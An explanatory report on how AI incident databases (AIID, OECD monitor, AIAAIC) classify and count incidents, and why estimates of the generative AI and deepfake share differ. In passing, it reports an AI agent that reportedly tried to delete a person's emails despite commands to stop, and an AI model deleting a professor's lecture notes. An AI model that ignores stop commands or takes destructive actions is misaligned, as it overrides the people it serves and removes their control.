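# The rising share of reported AI incidents that involve generative AI and deepfakes

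## What the databases count and how a share is calculated

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system harmed someone, and some also include near misses. Like the crash records that transport regulators keep, they are meant to help people avoid repeating past failures. Since 2022, a growing share of entries has concerned synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI generated or altered. Synthetic media accounts for about half of all entries in the AI Incident Database by one classification, and about one in seven in the OECD's monitor by the OECD's own classification.

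The higher figure comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a large language model (LLM) to sort the database's entries by type of system, risk and harm. For *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, divided the news in its monitor among 14 themes, including synthetic media. Much of the gap comes from how incidents are recorded: what qualifies as an incident, where one incident stops and the next begins, which year it belongs to, and what label it gets.

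### The three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit. Its executive director, McGregor (2026), traces the database to a 2018 spreadsheet in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, later introduced it to the public in *When AI Systems Fail*. Anyone may submit an event, and human editors decide whether to include it. By July 2026, the database's leaderboard credited its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. Atherton's incidents make up more than half of the database, which now holds about 1,600 according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

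LLMs select entries for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from a worldwide news feed, so it doesn't depend on volunteers or submissions. The project entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. AIM is by far the largest of the three databases, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards at the end of November 2026. Hazards make up a large part of AIM's total. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared AIM with the AIID in the spring, in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AIID had 1,460 incidents.

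Charlie Pownall founded the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository in 2019, as the data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine noted on beSpacific. It began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and grew into an open, public-interest resource, according to the OECD's catalogue page *AIAAIC Repository*. People curate it by hand. Anyone may submit a case through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it against a user guide. The form covers harms and also controversies, such as a backlash over a company's secrecy about its system.

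AIAAIC's current size is harder to determine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged all three databases as they stood in early September 2026 and found 2,872 incidents since 2016 in the AIID and AIAAIC combined. Since the AIID has about 1,600 incidents, AIAAIC must hold more than a thousand that the AIID lacks.

### What qualifies as an incident

OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with the case of a woman who gave 830,000 euros to scammers after they used generated images and deepfakes to convince her that Brad Pitt was courting her. Deepfakes are generated or altered images, audio or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. This case is clearly an incident, but its classification would be less obvious if a bank employee had stopped the transfers.

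The AIID would still count it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. Near harm means that the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended badly, and that something outside the system broke the chain. One of their own examples is a voice-cloning scam in which the victim is about to send money when a bank employee steps in. (A robot that detects its own fault and shuts itself down usually does not qualify, because the safeguard was built in.)

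The OECD's definition, from May 2024, requires actual harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm directly or indirectly. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
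- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the event could plausibly lead to one of these but has not, it is an AI hazard. The interrupted bank transfer cost nobody any money, so on a strict reading it is a hazard for the OECD and an incident for the AIID. A coder might still argue that the victim's distress is an injury to health, which would make the event an incident for both.

The AIID's rough counterpart to the hazard is the "issue", a harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected. Its editors keep issues separate from incidents. AIAAIC defines an incident more broadly, as a sudden public event that "causes or potentially causes harm", according to the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

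AIM also includes material that the AIID's editors would normally reject. In late November 2026 its newest entries included a JP Morgan forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs and a safety researcher's warning of catastrophe by 2027, both classified as hazards. Atherton and McGregor exclude forecasts unless the source also documents a concrete event. They also normally exclude aggregate claims that an editor cannot break down into identifiable cases. AIM has an entry titled *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), about a reported increase of nearly 900% in the volume of deepfakes, with no particular victim or video identified. Such an article raises AIM's count of synthetic media entries by one but would not normally add to the AIID's count of incidents.

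### Entries, reports and dates

An entry is a database's record of one incident, and a report is a news article or other document that editors attach to the entry. In March 2026 the AIID had 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents, according to MIT tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That is about four reports per incident, but the number varies widely. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 565 reports for 75 self-driving incidents. Measured against the AIID's October 2025 totals of 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, self-driving cars make up about 6% of entries and 11% of reports. Shares in the following sections are shares of entries unless otherwise stated.

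An event also counts as one entry no matter how many people it hurt. An AI Incident Database roundup from early 2025 lists two scams dated February 4, 2025, each as a single entry. In one, scammers allegedly used AI to pose as police in Thailand and defrauded 163 people. In the other, an AI voice scam allegedly defrauded a game and coffee store in Havre, Montana.

Where an event begins and ends is partly a matter of judgment. AIID editors may record a whole scam campaign as one incident and a single episode within it as another, if the episode has its own documentation and is worth finding on its own. AIM collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that anything published later is likely to appear as a separate event. *Whose Risks Count?* screened AIM for events in which AI had contributed to harm, regrouped the records and merged duplicates into the other two databases.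 This left 6,129 incidents that AIM alone supplied, although AIM had already listed 9,218 in the spring. Some of the missing incidents were already in the AIID or AIAAIC, but the difference still gives an idea of how much a count can change when different rules are applied to the same news.

Editors give an AIID entry the date of the event if they can establish it, and otherwise use the date of a lawsuit, first report or publication. They may create the entry later. Incident 919, a deepfake of the journalist Maria Ressa that promoted a cryptocurrency scam, is dated February 6, 2024, but appears in the roundup for February and March 2025, so it raised the 2024 total after that year had ended.

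Adding entries for events from earlier months or years is called backfilling, and it makes published totals out of date. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its figures may differ from the live database because the AIID keeps updating past years. Press coverage can also be slow, with an average reporting delay of 170 days for the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied. Counts for recent years are therefore the most likely to be incomplete.

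AIM runs daily on fresh news, so its dates in effect follow the coverage. An entry dated November 27, 2026 describes a surge of data breaches in South Korea, which its LLM-written summary places in the first ten months of 2023. Either the LLM got the year wrong or the news was three years old. Sorting AIAAIC by year poses a similar problem. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 AIAAIC cases, records the year each incident became publicly known and notes that the incident might have happened earlier.

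### Generative AI, synthetic media and deepfakes

Generative AI covers systems that produce text, computer code, images, audio or video. Synthetic media includes only the images, audio and video. Deepfakes are synthetic media that falsely show a real person. News stories often use the three terms interchangeably.

Three cases show the differences between generative AI, synthetic media and deepfakes. Atherton and McGregor cite a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. It involves generative AI but not synthetic media, because the output was text. In November 2026 Iranian state media released an AI-generated video of drone attacks on the headquarters of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which the OECD's monitor lists as a hazard. The video is synthetic media, but going by the monitor's description it is not a deepfake, because it shows buildings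 under attack and no real person. The same week, Spain's Popular Party altered a video of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez to change his words and dress him in a Moroccan football jersey. That video is a deepfake and belongs in all three categories.

The same set of entries therefore yields three different shares, with generative AI always the largest and deepfakes the smallest. The MIT figure of about half refers to systems whose purpose is to generate video, voice or images. Under the same coding, the share for generative AI as a whole must be higher because it also includes chatbots and legal drafting tools. The share for deepfakes in the strict sense should be lower. Headline writers can use the word "deepfake" loosely, but AIID editors are supposed to use the tag only where the source supports a deceptive depiction of a real person. They are supposed to use the voice-cloning tag only where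 the source establishes that someone imitated a particular voice.

### How a share moves

A share is the number of entries of one kind divided by all entries for the same period. Here is an invented database over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 after backfilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI entries | 20 | 150 | 200 |
| All other entries | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 250 | 300 |
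| Generative AI share | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Share of all others | 80% | 40% | 33% |

Between the two years, the generative share triples. The share of other incidents, such as self-driving crashes and wrongful arrests, halves from 80% to 40%, but their number rises from 80 to 100. Someone who saw only the percentages might think the older problems were fading. The same caution applies to the real MIT AI Risk Initiative tracker, where the proportion of incidents that stem from a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The number of such incidents could still have risen.

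Suppose an editor spends a month looking for deepfake scams that the database missed in year 2, and adds 50. The generative share rises from 60% (150 of 250) to 67% (200 of 300), even though the number of actual incidents hasn't changed. If the editor had looked for self-driving crashes instead and added 50, the share would have fallen to 50% (150 of 300). The effect is stronger for a narrower category. If 80 of the original 150 generative entries were deepfakes, the 50 new scams would raise the deepfake share from 32% to 43%. This is a practical concern in a database where one person has contributed more than half of the incidents.

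The choice of denominator matters just as much. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents seem to get more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share of synthetic media also depends on whether hazards are included in the total. Of 17 AIM entries from November 26 and 27, 2026, ten were hazards and seven were incidents. Synthetic media figured in four of the incidents and one of the hazards, the Iranian video, so it accounted for 57% of incidents but 29% of all entries. Two days of news are far too little for an estimate, but a lower share among hazards is plausible. Most of the hazards here were warnings about cyberattacks, weapons or jobs, whereas a deepfake usually makes the news after somebody has circulated it.

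## The AI Incident Database

The most widely quoted growth figures for AI incidents come from the AIID through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A chapter of the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual number stayed under 100 until 2022.

### Yearly totals

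The increase from 233 to 362 incidents is 55%, but 233 is an outdated count for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), from the previous edition, already gave that number, and AIID editors later added more incidents from 2024. By July 2, 2025, the database held 265 incidents from 2024, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). Stanford HAI notes in a 2026 footnote that totals for past years keep changing, but it did not update the 2024 figure. Measured from 265, the increase is 37%.

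That lower rate understates growth in 2025, though, because the 265 includes six months of late additions and the 362 probably includes about one. Stanford's two figures were each taken soon after the year they cover. Atherton's periodic roundups of new entries give the date of each incident, so both totals can be roughly updated. The additions listed from November 2025 through July 2026 bring 2024 to at least 284, and those from May through July 2026 bring 2025 to at least 403. On those numbers growth was about 42%, though both totals leave out some months of additions.

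People already use the frozen figures as a time series. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, cites 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025 as evidence that documented harm has more than doubled. Updated counts would probably still show the doubling, since late additions have raised the 2025 count as well, but the yearly growth rates are less reliable.

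The news outlet Cybernews also counted incidents in the database and found 346 for 2025, as TechRound reported. Voice&Data had published that number by January 21, 2026. Stanford's count looks slightly later, because the accompanying OECD search runs to February 2. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for November through January helps explain the gap of 16 between the two counts. It lists 34 entries, numbered 1328 to 1361, that editors apparently added from January 3 onward, and 17 of them have 2025 dates. Cybernews most likely counted around New Year and Stanford about a month later.

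The database is growing faster. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) had a little over 750 incidents to study for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, so more than half of the roughly 1,600 in the MIT tracker were added later. Editors added 108 entries from November 2025 through January 2026, 109 from February through April and 148 from May through July. The highest incident number was 1618 in July and has since reached at least 1783, according to the database's page *Large language model developers*.

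### Shares of generated media and malicious use

Cybernews, The National, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the TIME reporter Harry Booth have measured how much of the database concerns deepfakes or malicious use, at different times and with different labels. Booth used MIT's classifications for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026).

| Category and source | Result | Period of the incidents | State of the database |
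|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (The National) | 17% of all entries | 2014 to mid-2025 | July 2, 2025 |
| Deepfakes (The National) | Almost a third | 2023 to mid-2025 | July 2, 2025 |
| Fake audio, video or images (Cybernews) | 179 of 346, or 52% | 2025 | Around New Year 2026 |
| Malicious actors (MIT) | 35% | All years | About 1,200 entries, probably fall 2025 |
| Malicious actors (MIT) | 57% | 2025, probably incomplete | The same |
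| Systems for generating video, voice or images (MIT) | Around half | Not stated, probably recent years | Undated |
| Deepfake video (Booth) | More than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined | Since 2023 | Before late December 2025 |

The figure of "around half" is probably a share of recent entries, not of the whole database, though the MIT AI Risk Initiative doesn't say what period it covers. The National's figures imply about 1,105 entries in July 2025. Roughly 500 of those were for events before 2023, when deepfake entries were still close to zero, according to Abraham and colleagues. For half of today's 1,600 entries to involve synthetic media, nearly three quarters of those for events since the start of 2023 would have to, but Cybernews found only 52% for 2025.

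The malicious-actor category only partly overlaps with synthetic media. It includes surveillance and cyberattacks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative put 329 of the category's 426 entries in the subdomain "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". Under the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, that subdomain also covers blackmail, plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery. If 426 entries are 35% of the total, the total was about 1,200, the size of the database in October 2025. The 57% figure for 2025 therefore probably covers only part of the year.

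An older automatic classification on the same AIID page put 283 of 988 entries, or 29%, in the malicious category. The all-time share climbs slowly because the total still includes hundreds of older entries on subjects like biased algorithms and car crashes. The number of new reports on some of those older subjects may also be falling. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022.

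Deepfake counts also depend on who applies the label. The National found 190 deepfake entries in July 2025, while Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 through September. New cases can't explain most of that difference, so the two counts must have used different criteria. From August through October, editors added only 101 entries of all kinds, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for those months lists 38 of them under deepfakes.

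Cybernews used "deepfake" broadly, for any fake audio, video or image. Its breakdown is still useful because it counts deepfakes separately from fraud. It found 132 fraud cases, 107 of which used deepfakes, and 72 deepfake cases that weren't fraud. Another 37 cases concerned violent or unsafe content, including dangerous advice from chatbots.

### The 148 entries added from May to July 2026

Atherton's more recent *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers May through July, sorts all 148 new entries into ten groups. The table lists the groups most likely to involve generative AI first and adds up their shares.

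| Editor's group, shortened | Entries | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 18% |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | 12 | 26% |
| Political influence operations | 25 | 43% |
| Other synthetic-media misuse, privacy and reputation | 12 | 51% |
| Faulty legal, policy and journalistic records | 19 | 64% |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | 72% |
| Robots, vehicles and physical safety | 18 | 84% |
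| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 91% |
| Policing, civil rights and public services | 8 | 97% |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 100% |

By this count, synthetic media accounts for about half of the new entries and generative AI for about 72%. Both numbers are approximate because Atherton grouped the cases by theme, not by technology. The scam group includes a network of 15,500 web domains that promoted AI-themed investments but may not have used AI. The political group includes a case in which Gemini and Grok misidentified an authentic photograph, which involves generative AI but no synthetic media.

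The generative total also leaves out several entries in the agent and cybersecurity group that involve LLMs, such as one about an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop. If all 11 entries in that group counted as generative, the total would be 79%.

The previous batch was similar. In Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February through April, scams, political misinformation, sexual imagery and misuse of people's likenesses or private data make up 61 of 109 entries, or 56%. Adding faulty records and chatbot harms raises the share to 73%. The 56% is somewhat too high because the group for likenesses and private data includes robot vacuums that exposed camera footage.

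### How editors shape the mix

Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how often harms occurred, because the groups partly reflect what he had time to research. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and then work backward through earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries from May through July concern Kosovo, as does one of the scams. The same batch contains a series of robotaxi incidents, several from months earlier.

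Without the 15 entries from the Kosovo search, the synthetic media share of the batch falls from 51% to 46% (61 of 133). Without the 11 from the robotaxi search, it rises to 55% (76 of 137). Leaving out both sets gives exactly 50%. The two searches happened to offset each other, but the share would have been noticeably different in a quarter with only one of them.

Such searches also add incidents to past years. During the spring, Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents the database had missed. He found a 2023 scam using the footballer Luka Modrić and several fake medical endorsements from Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024. Stanford HAI describes the AIID's coverage as skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents, so a search in Kosovo corrects one bias, but only for one country at a time. An election full of fake videos drew the editor there.

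Two other editorial choices probably lower the deepfake count. The AIID generally leaves out political satire made with AI, though it did record an altered arrest photo that the White House shared. In 2025 the editors also began linking reports of a long-running investment fraud called Quantum AI to a single entry, Incident 1236, but a deepfake of Ireland's prime minister promoting Quantum AI became a separate entry in June 2026.

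### How the MIT tracker assigns labels

Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, developed the tracker's classifier. A post on the AI Incident Database blog presented it as a proof of concept. The tracker's LLM labels each incident by the system's purpose, the type of risk, the cause, the severity of the harm and the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The reliability of the trends depends on how accurately the LLM assigns these labels.

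The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident independently. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels, which the team compared with the answers of eight LLMs.

The two reviewers often disagreed. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU risk level. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero against the consensus. The models did better on the type of risk, where most came close to the reviewers' level of agreement with each other, and on causes, where all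 exceeded it. After the team rewrote the instructions for the EU risk level, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

Ten incidents are enough to reveal a serious failure, like the one on EU risk levels, but too few to establish how accurate a model is. If a model agrees with the consensus on eight of ten, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. The team also revised its instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then reported success. It plans a larger study with separate test cases.

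The human baseline is also rather lenient. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting one reviewer's answer each time. They agree with each other 60% of the time, but on average each agrees with the consensus 80% of the time. A model that matches the consensus on seven incidents would beat the 60% human baseline, even though it matches the consensus less often than the average reviewer does.

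The most important limitation of the estimate for synthetic media's share, around half, is that it depends on labels for a system's purpose, which the pilot didn't test. Purpose is probably easier to judge than severity, since many reports just describe a deepfake video. Cybernews's 52% and the 51% from Atherton's groups are also about half, and neither figure uses the tracker's labels.

Labels can also change between versions of the tracker. The version with about 1,200 entries labeled 35% of them high risk under the AI Act, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative now gives 26% for the full dataset. Both percentages come to roughly 420 entries. Either almost none of the 400 newer incidents were high risk, or the classifier now labels some of the old ones differently. The second explanation is more likely, so comparing percentages from different versions can mislead.

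### Incidents with no known AI developer

Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. According to Atherton, this is because when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, reporters name Meta but can't say which tool the scammers used. The database has a page for *Unknown deepfake technology*, which it lists as the implicated system in cases such as a sextortion campaign against a Nashville meteorologist.

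When the tool is unknown, the evidence that AI was involved varies a lot. In one case from the May to July batch, a court identified AI-generated citations in a lawyer's filing. A fake video of a politician usually stays online, where fact-checkers can examine it, but a phone call often leaves nothing to examine. One entry concerns a man in Washington state who lost $13,000 to a caller who sounded like his daughter. Unless someone recorded such a call, it's difficult to rule out a human impersonator. People and chatbots also mistake real footage for AI. In March 2026, Grok reportedly called an authentic video of Benjamin Netanyahu a deepfake.

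The editors signal this uncertainty by using "purported" or "purportedly" in 15 of the 27 titles in the scam group of the May to July batch. A chart of yearly totals still counts each of these cases as one AI incident. But mistakes about scams alone would have to be very common to change the overall picture. If a third of the 27 scams involved no AI, removing them would lower the synthetic media share of the batch from 51% to 48%.

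## The OECD monitor and the AIAAIC repository

AIM uses LLMs to classify events as incidents, write the entries and merge duplicates, tasks that editors do at the AIID. AIM's trends therefore depend on how this software works and whether it has changed over time.

### From news article to entry

Event Registry, a commercial news service, supplies the raw material. It processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into an event, and tags the event with concepts. AIM takes events with tags such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". That leaves about 1,000 events a day, which go through four steps, according to the OECD:

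1. A small LLM, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and discards events that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models then classify each article in the event from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an incident's three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, the event drops out.
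3. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, harm types, affected groups and other details. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' national rankings.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

AIM's four-day limit on adding articles can create duplicates when a case goes through the courts. In late October 2026, AIM added an entry on the sentencing of a football coach in Alberta who had used AI to make sexualized images of underage players. Police had arrested him in 2025. If the arrest was also reported in the news, AIM may well have entries for the same crime in both years.

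The steps also produce some mistakes. On October 30, 2026, OECD entries gave conflicting accounts of a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One entry, classified as an incident, describes the theft as an AI-driven hack. The other, classified as a hazard, covers Elon Musk's warning of future AI heists, and its explanation attributes the theft to human attackers with no AI involvement.

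The software can also merge unrelated stories into one entry, as it probably did in OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024). The entry is about scammers who impersonated executives in a fake video meeting and got finance staff in Hong Kong to transfer the money, but an explanation in it concerns non-consensual deepfake images, extortion and cyberstalking.

### The change of method in November 2024

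OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the much simpler classifier that AIM relied on until November 2024. It processed one sentence at a time. Software picked out pairs of names in the sentence, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and the classifier classified the sentence by whether it described an AI incident involving both. It was trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar examples that weren't incidents.

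On 339 further examples, 89% of the sentences it flagged were real incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the real ones (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 90. Because 245 of the 339 examples were incidents, a program that flagged every sentence would have had a precision of 72% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 84, only six points lower.

The old classifier may also have favored car crashes, because crash reports usually name a carmaker and a product, while the tool behind a deepfake scam and its maker are often unknown. If so, the switch to LLMs would have raised the share of deepfakes even if the news had stayed the same. The monitor may also cover more languages now, since the old documentation refers to English articles and Stanford HAI describes the current pipeline as multilingual.

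The OECD is applying the new method to older entries to make the series consistent, but it hasn't announced that this work is finished. In September 2025 it described the re-coding as under way, and the same sentence was still on its methodology page in early December 2026, though the page may be out of date. The re-coding has reached at least some entries from late 2023. OECD's *Narayana Murthy Targeted by Deepfake Endorsement Scam Using AI-Generated Content* (2023), about fake videos of the Infosys founder endorsing trading apps, includes a written explanation of its label, which the old classifier could not have produced.

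According to the OECD, the re-coding covers incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. Even if completed, it can remove false alarms from the earlier years but can't recover events that the old classifier missed. It could therefore make the rise in incidents look steeper than it was.

The share of hazards has also grown. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, used data from August 2024 and found that AIM marked 25% of its entries as future threats. By the spring of 2026, hazards made up 37% of the total. This could be because the news contains more warnings or because the LLMs classify reports as hazards more readily.

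The OECD monitor seems to have made a smaller change in 2026. In April it listed a South Korean brokerage's fraud detection system as an incident because the system had *prevented* losses. By November, a separate "Beneficial Use" category for AI that counters some outside harm had appeared in the LLM's explanations, though the methodology page doesn't describe it. This category should keep entries like the brokerage's out of the incident count, which would slightly raise the share of all other incidents, including deepfakes.

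### The 14 themes

The OECD's February 2026 trends paper compares the shares of 14 themes in years before and after the 2024 switch. Synthetic media's share rose above 14% by 2025, while that of autonomous vehicles fell from nearly 18% to below 8%. Other themes rose and fell with the news, including political manipulation, which peaked above 20%, and chatbots, which had short spikes.

The paper also puts the average number of incidents at 92 a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. Together, the totals and shares give rough monthly numbers for two of the themes:

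| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents per month | 92 | 324 |
| Autonomous vehicles, share | Nearly 18% | Below 8% |
| Autonomous vehicles, incidents per month | About 17 | Up to 26 |
| Synthetic media, share | Not stated | Above 14% |
| Synthetic media, incidents per month | Not stated | At least 45 |

The number of vehicle incidents may thus have risen by about half even though their share more than halved. The number would have fallen only if the share in 2025 was below about 5%. Both estimates assume that the two vehicle percentages apply to 2022 and 2025, and that they are shares of incidents. The OECD's abstract, however, refers to "proportional media coverage", so a heavily reported crash may count for more than one that received little coverage.

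Other sources support the 2025 total. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives about 330 new incident reports a month for that year. Stanford HAI reports a six-month average of 326, with a peak of 435 in January 2026.

The number has probably kept rising since. AIM's total grew from about 14,557 entries in late April 2026 to about 18,935 on November 12, an average of 22 new entries a day. (The methodology page gives two different rates, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.) If 63% of the new entries were incidents, the same share as in AIM's total that spring, AIM added about 425 incidents a month. The 2024 switch can't explain this later growth, although some of the new entries may be older events.

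### Incidents as a share of AI news

AI news has grown at least as fast as AIM's incident count. At a conference in Singapore in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. According to AIM's front page, that share has fallen, though the two statements may cover different periods.

If incidents rose three and a half times between 2022 and 2025 without becoming a larger share of AI news, then AI news must have grown at least as much. The rising total is therefore weak evidence that a larger part of AI news is now about harm. But if incidents as a whole only kept pace with AI news, a theme that gained share among incidents, such as synthetic media, must have grown faster than AI news.

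### Why 14% understates generative AI

The 14% is one theme's share, and themes don't correspond to technologies. A deepfake of a politician may be classified under political manipulation, a fake nude image of a schoolgirl under child safety, and a cloned voice under fraud. Chatbots have their own theme. In the MIT tracker, which categorizes by a system's purpose, the largest category is deepfake video generation.

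AIM's own entries show that the difference can be large. The newest entries on November 2 and those on the OECD's front page ten days later included 20 incidents. Only three clearly involved synthetic media: a fake hospital photo of a Greek singer, the Alberta coach's images, and AI-generated influencers in shopping scams.

At least 12 of the 20 involved generative AI. In one, a man used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. In another, Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. The 12 also include a few cases where generated content didn't cause the harm, such as a breach of business accounts at Anthropic.

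The share of incidents involving synthetic media varies a lot from day to day. Among the newest entries, it was five of eight in late April and four of seven in late November. Across all four dates, it was 12 of 35, or 34%. Even if these were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. But a true share of 14% would be surprisingly low, which fits the idea that the OECD's other themes contain many deepfakes.

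Some entries push the count the other way because they describe deepfakes in general. One is the OECD's entry *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025*, which is based on an article about a trend. According to the LLM's explanation, the entry is an incident because harm that has already happened takes precedence over the future risks the article also discusses. The LLM assigned it five types of harm and four industries.

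An older entry, the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Cause Widespread Harm* (2024), includes a Fox News article on four ways to fight deepfakes. Some of the cases that such articles draw on may already have their own entries, so AIM can count them twice. Journalists write more of these overviews when a subject is popular, so the double counting would exaggerate a rise in deepfake incidents.

### AIAAIC

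No one seems to have published the yearly share of AIAAIC cases that involve generative AI or deepfakes. The repository has the data to calculate it, since its curators record the technology behind each case. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes AIAAIC's description of its spreadsheet, which users can filter by location, industry, technology, system, type of transparency and impact. AIAAIC invites people to copy the sheet if they want to filter it, but reserves its impact data for premium members.

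AIAAIC's web page lists entries by the year curators added them, so a deepfake from 2021 that someone entered in 2024 would appear under 2024. The count for a year could therefore rise because curators added more entries, even if there were no more incidents that year.

The result would probably also be lower than the AIID's share of about half, because AIAAIC has a wider scope that includes algorithms and automation that may not be AI. AIAAIC also covers controversies over secrecy, and a government's scoring system fits that category better than an anonymous scammer's deepfake.

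Differences in coding make it hard to combine AIAAIC with the other databases. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compares AIAAIC with the AIID and finds that they differ greatly in structure and level of detail. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) proposes a common set of harm categories and tests it with crowdsourced annotators. Harm categories would still not separate a deepfake from a hand-edited photo, so calculating the share of incidents that involve generative AI also requires the technology field.

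### Child-related incidents from all three databases

Researchers can get around incompatible labels by recoding every case. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* for 1,331 incidents involving children, taking 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Each incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one person under 18, and have enough documentation for the team to identify a harm and a cause. They modeled their approach on *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which analyzed 499 incidents. All of those involved generative AI, so that study can't be used to calculate generative AI's share of incidents either.

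After a pilot, two team members coded each incident independently and settled disagreements by consensus. They measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for the type of failure. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on failures as provisional.

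The number of incidents was low and flat through the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and accelerated after 2022. Malicious use grew especially fast from 2023 to 2025, which Jiao and colleagues link to deepfake sexual abuse material, grooming and impersonation. The most common type of failure, with 398 incidents compared with 228 for malicious use, was the use of AI in ways that violate the norms of a setting, such as expectations about age or consent.

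Because 86% of the incidents come from AIM, this is mostly AIM's trend and may also reflect the change of method in November 2024. Jiao and colleagues excluded duplicates, but their methods section doesn't explain how they identified them. Matching incidents across the three databases would miss some duplicates, because AIM can split one case into several entries. One of the study's examples is a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. A case like that can return to the news with every court filing, long after AIM's four-day window has closed, and the later coverage could create new entries.

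The study doesn't give a share for generative AI. Some of its chart titles include "generative AI harms", but the incidents also include a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The closest categories are sexualization (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131). Together they make up 34% of the total, though not all of these incidents involve generated images.

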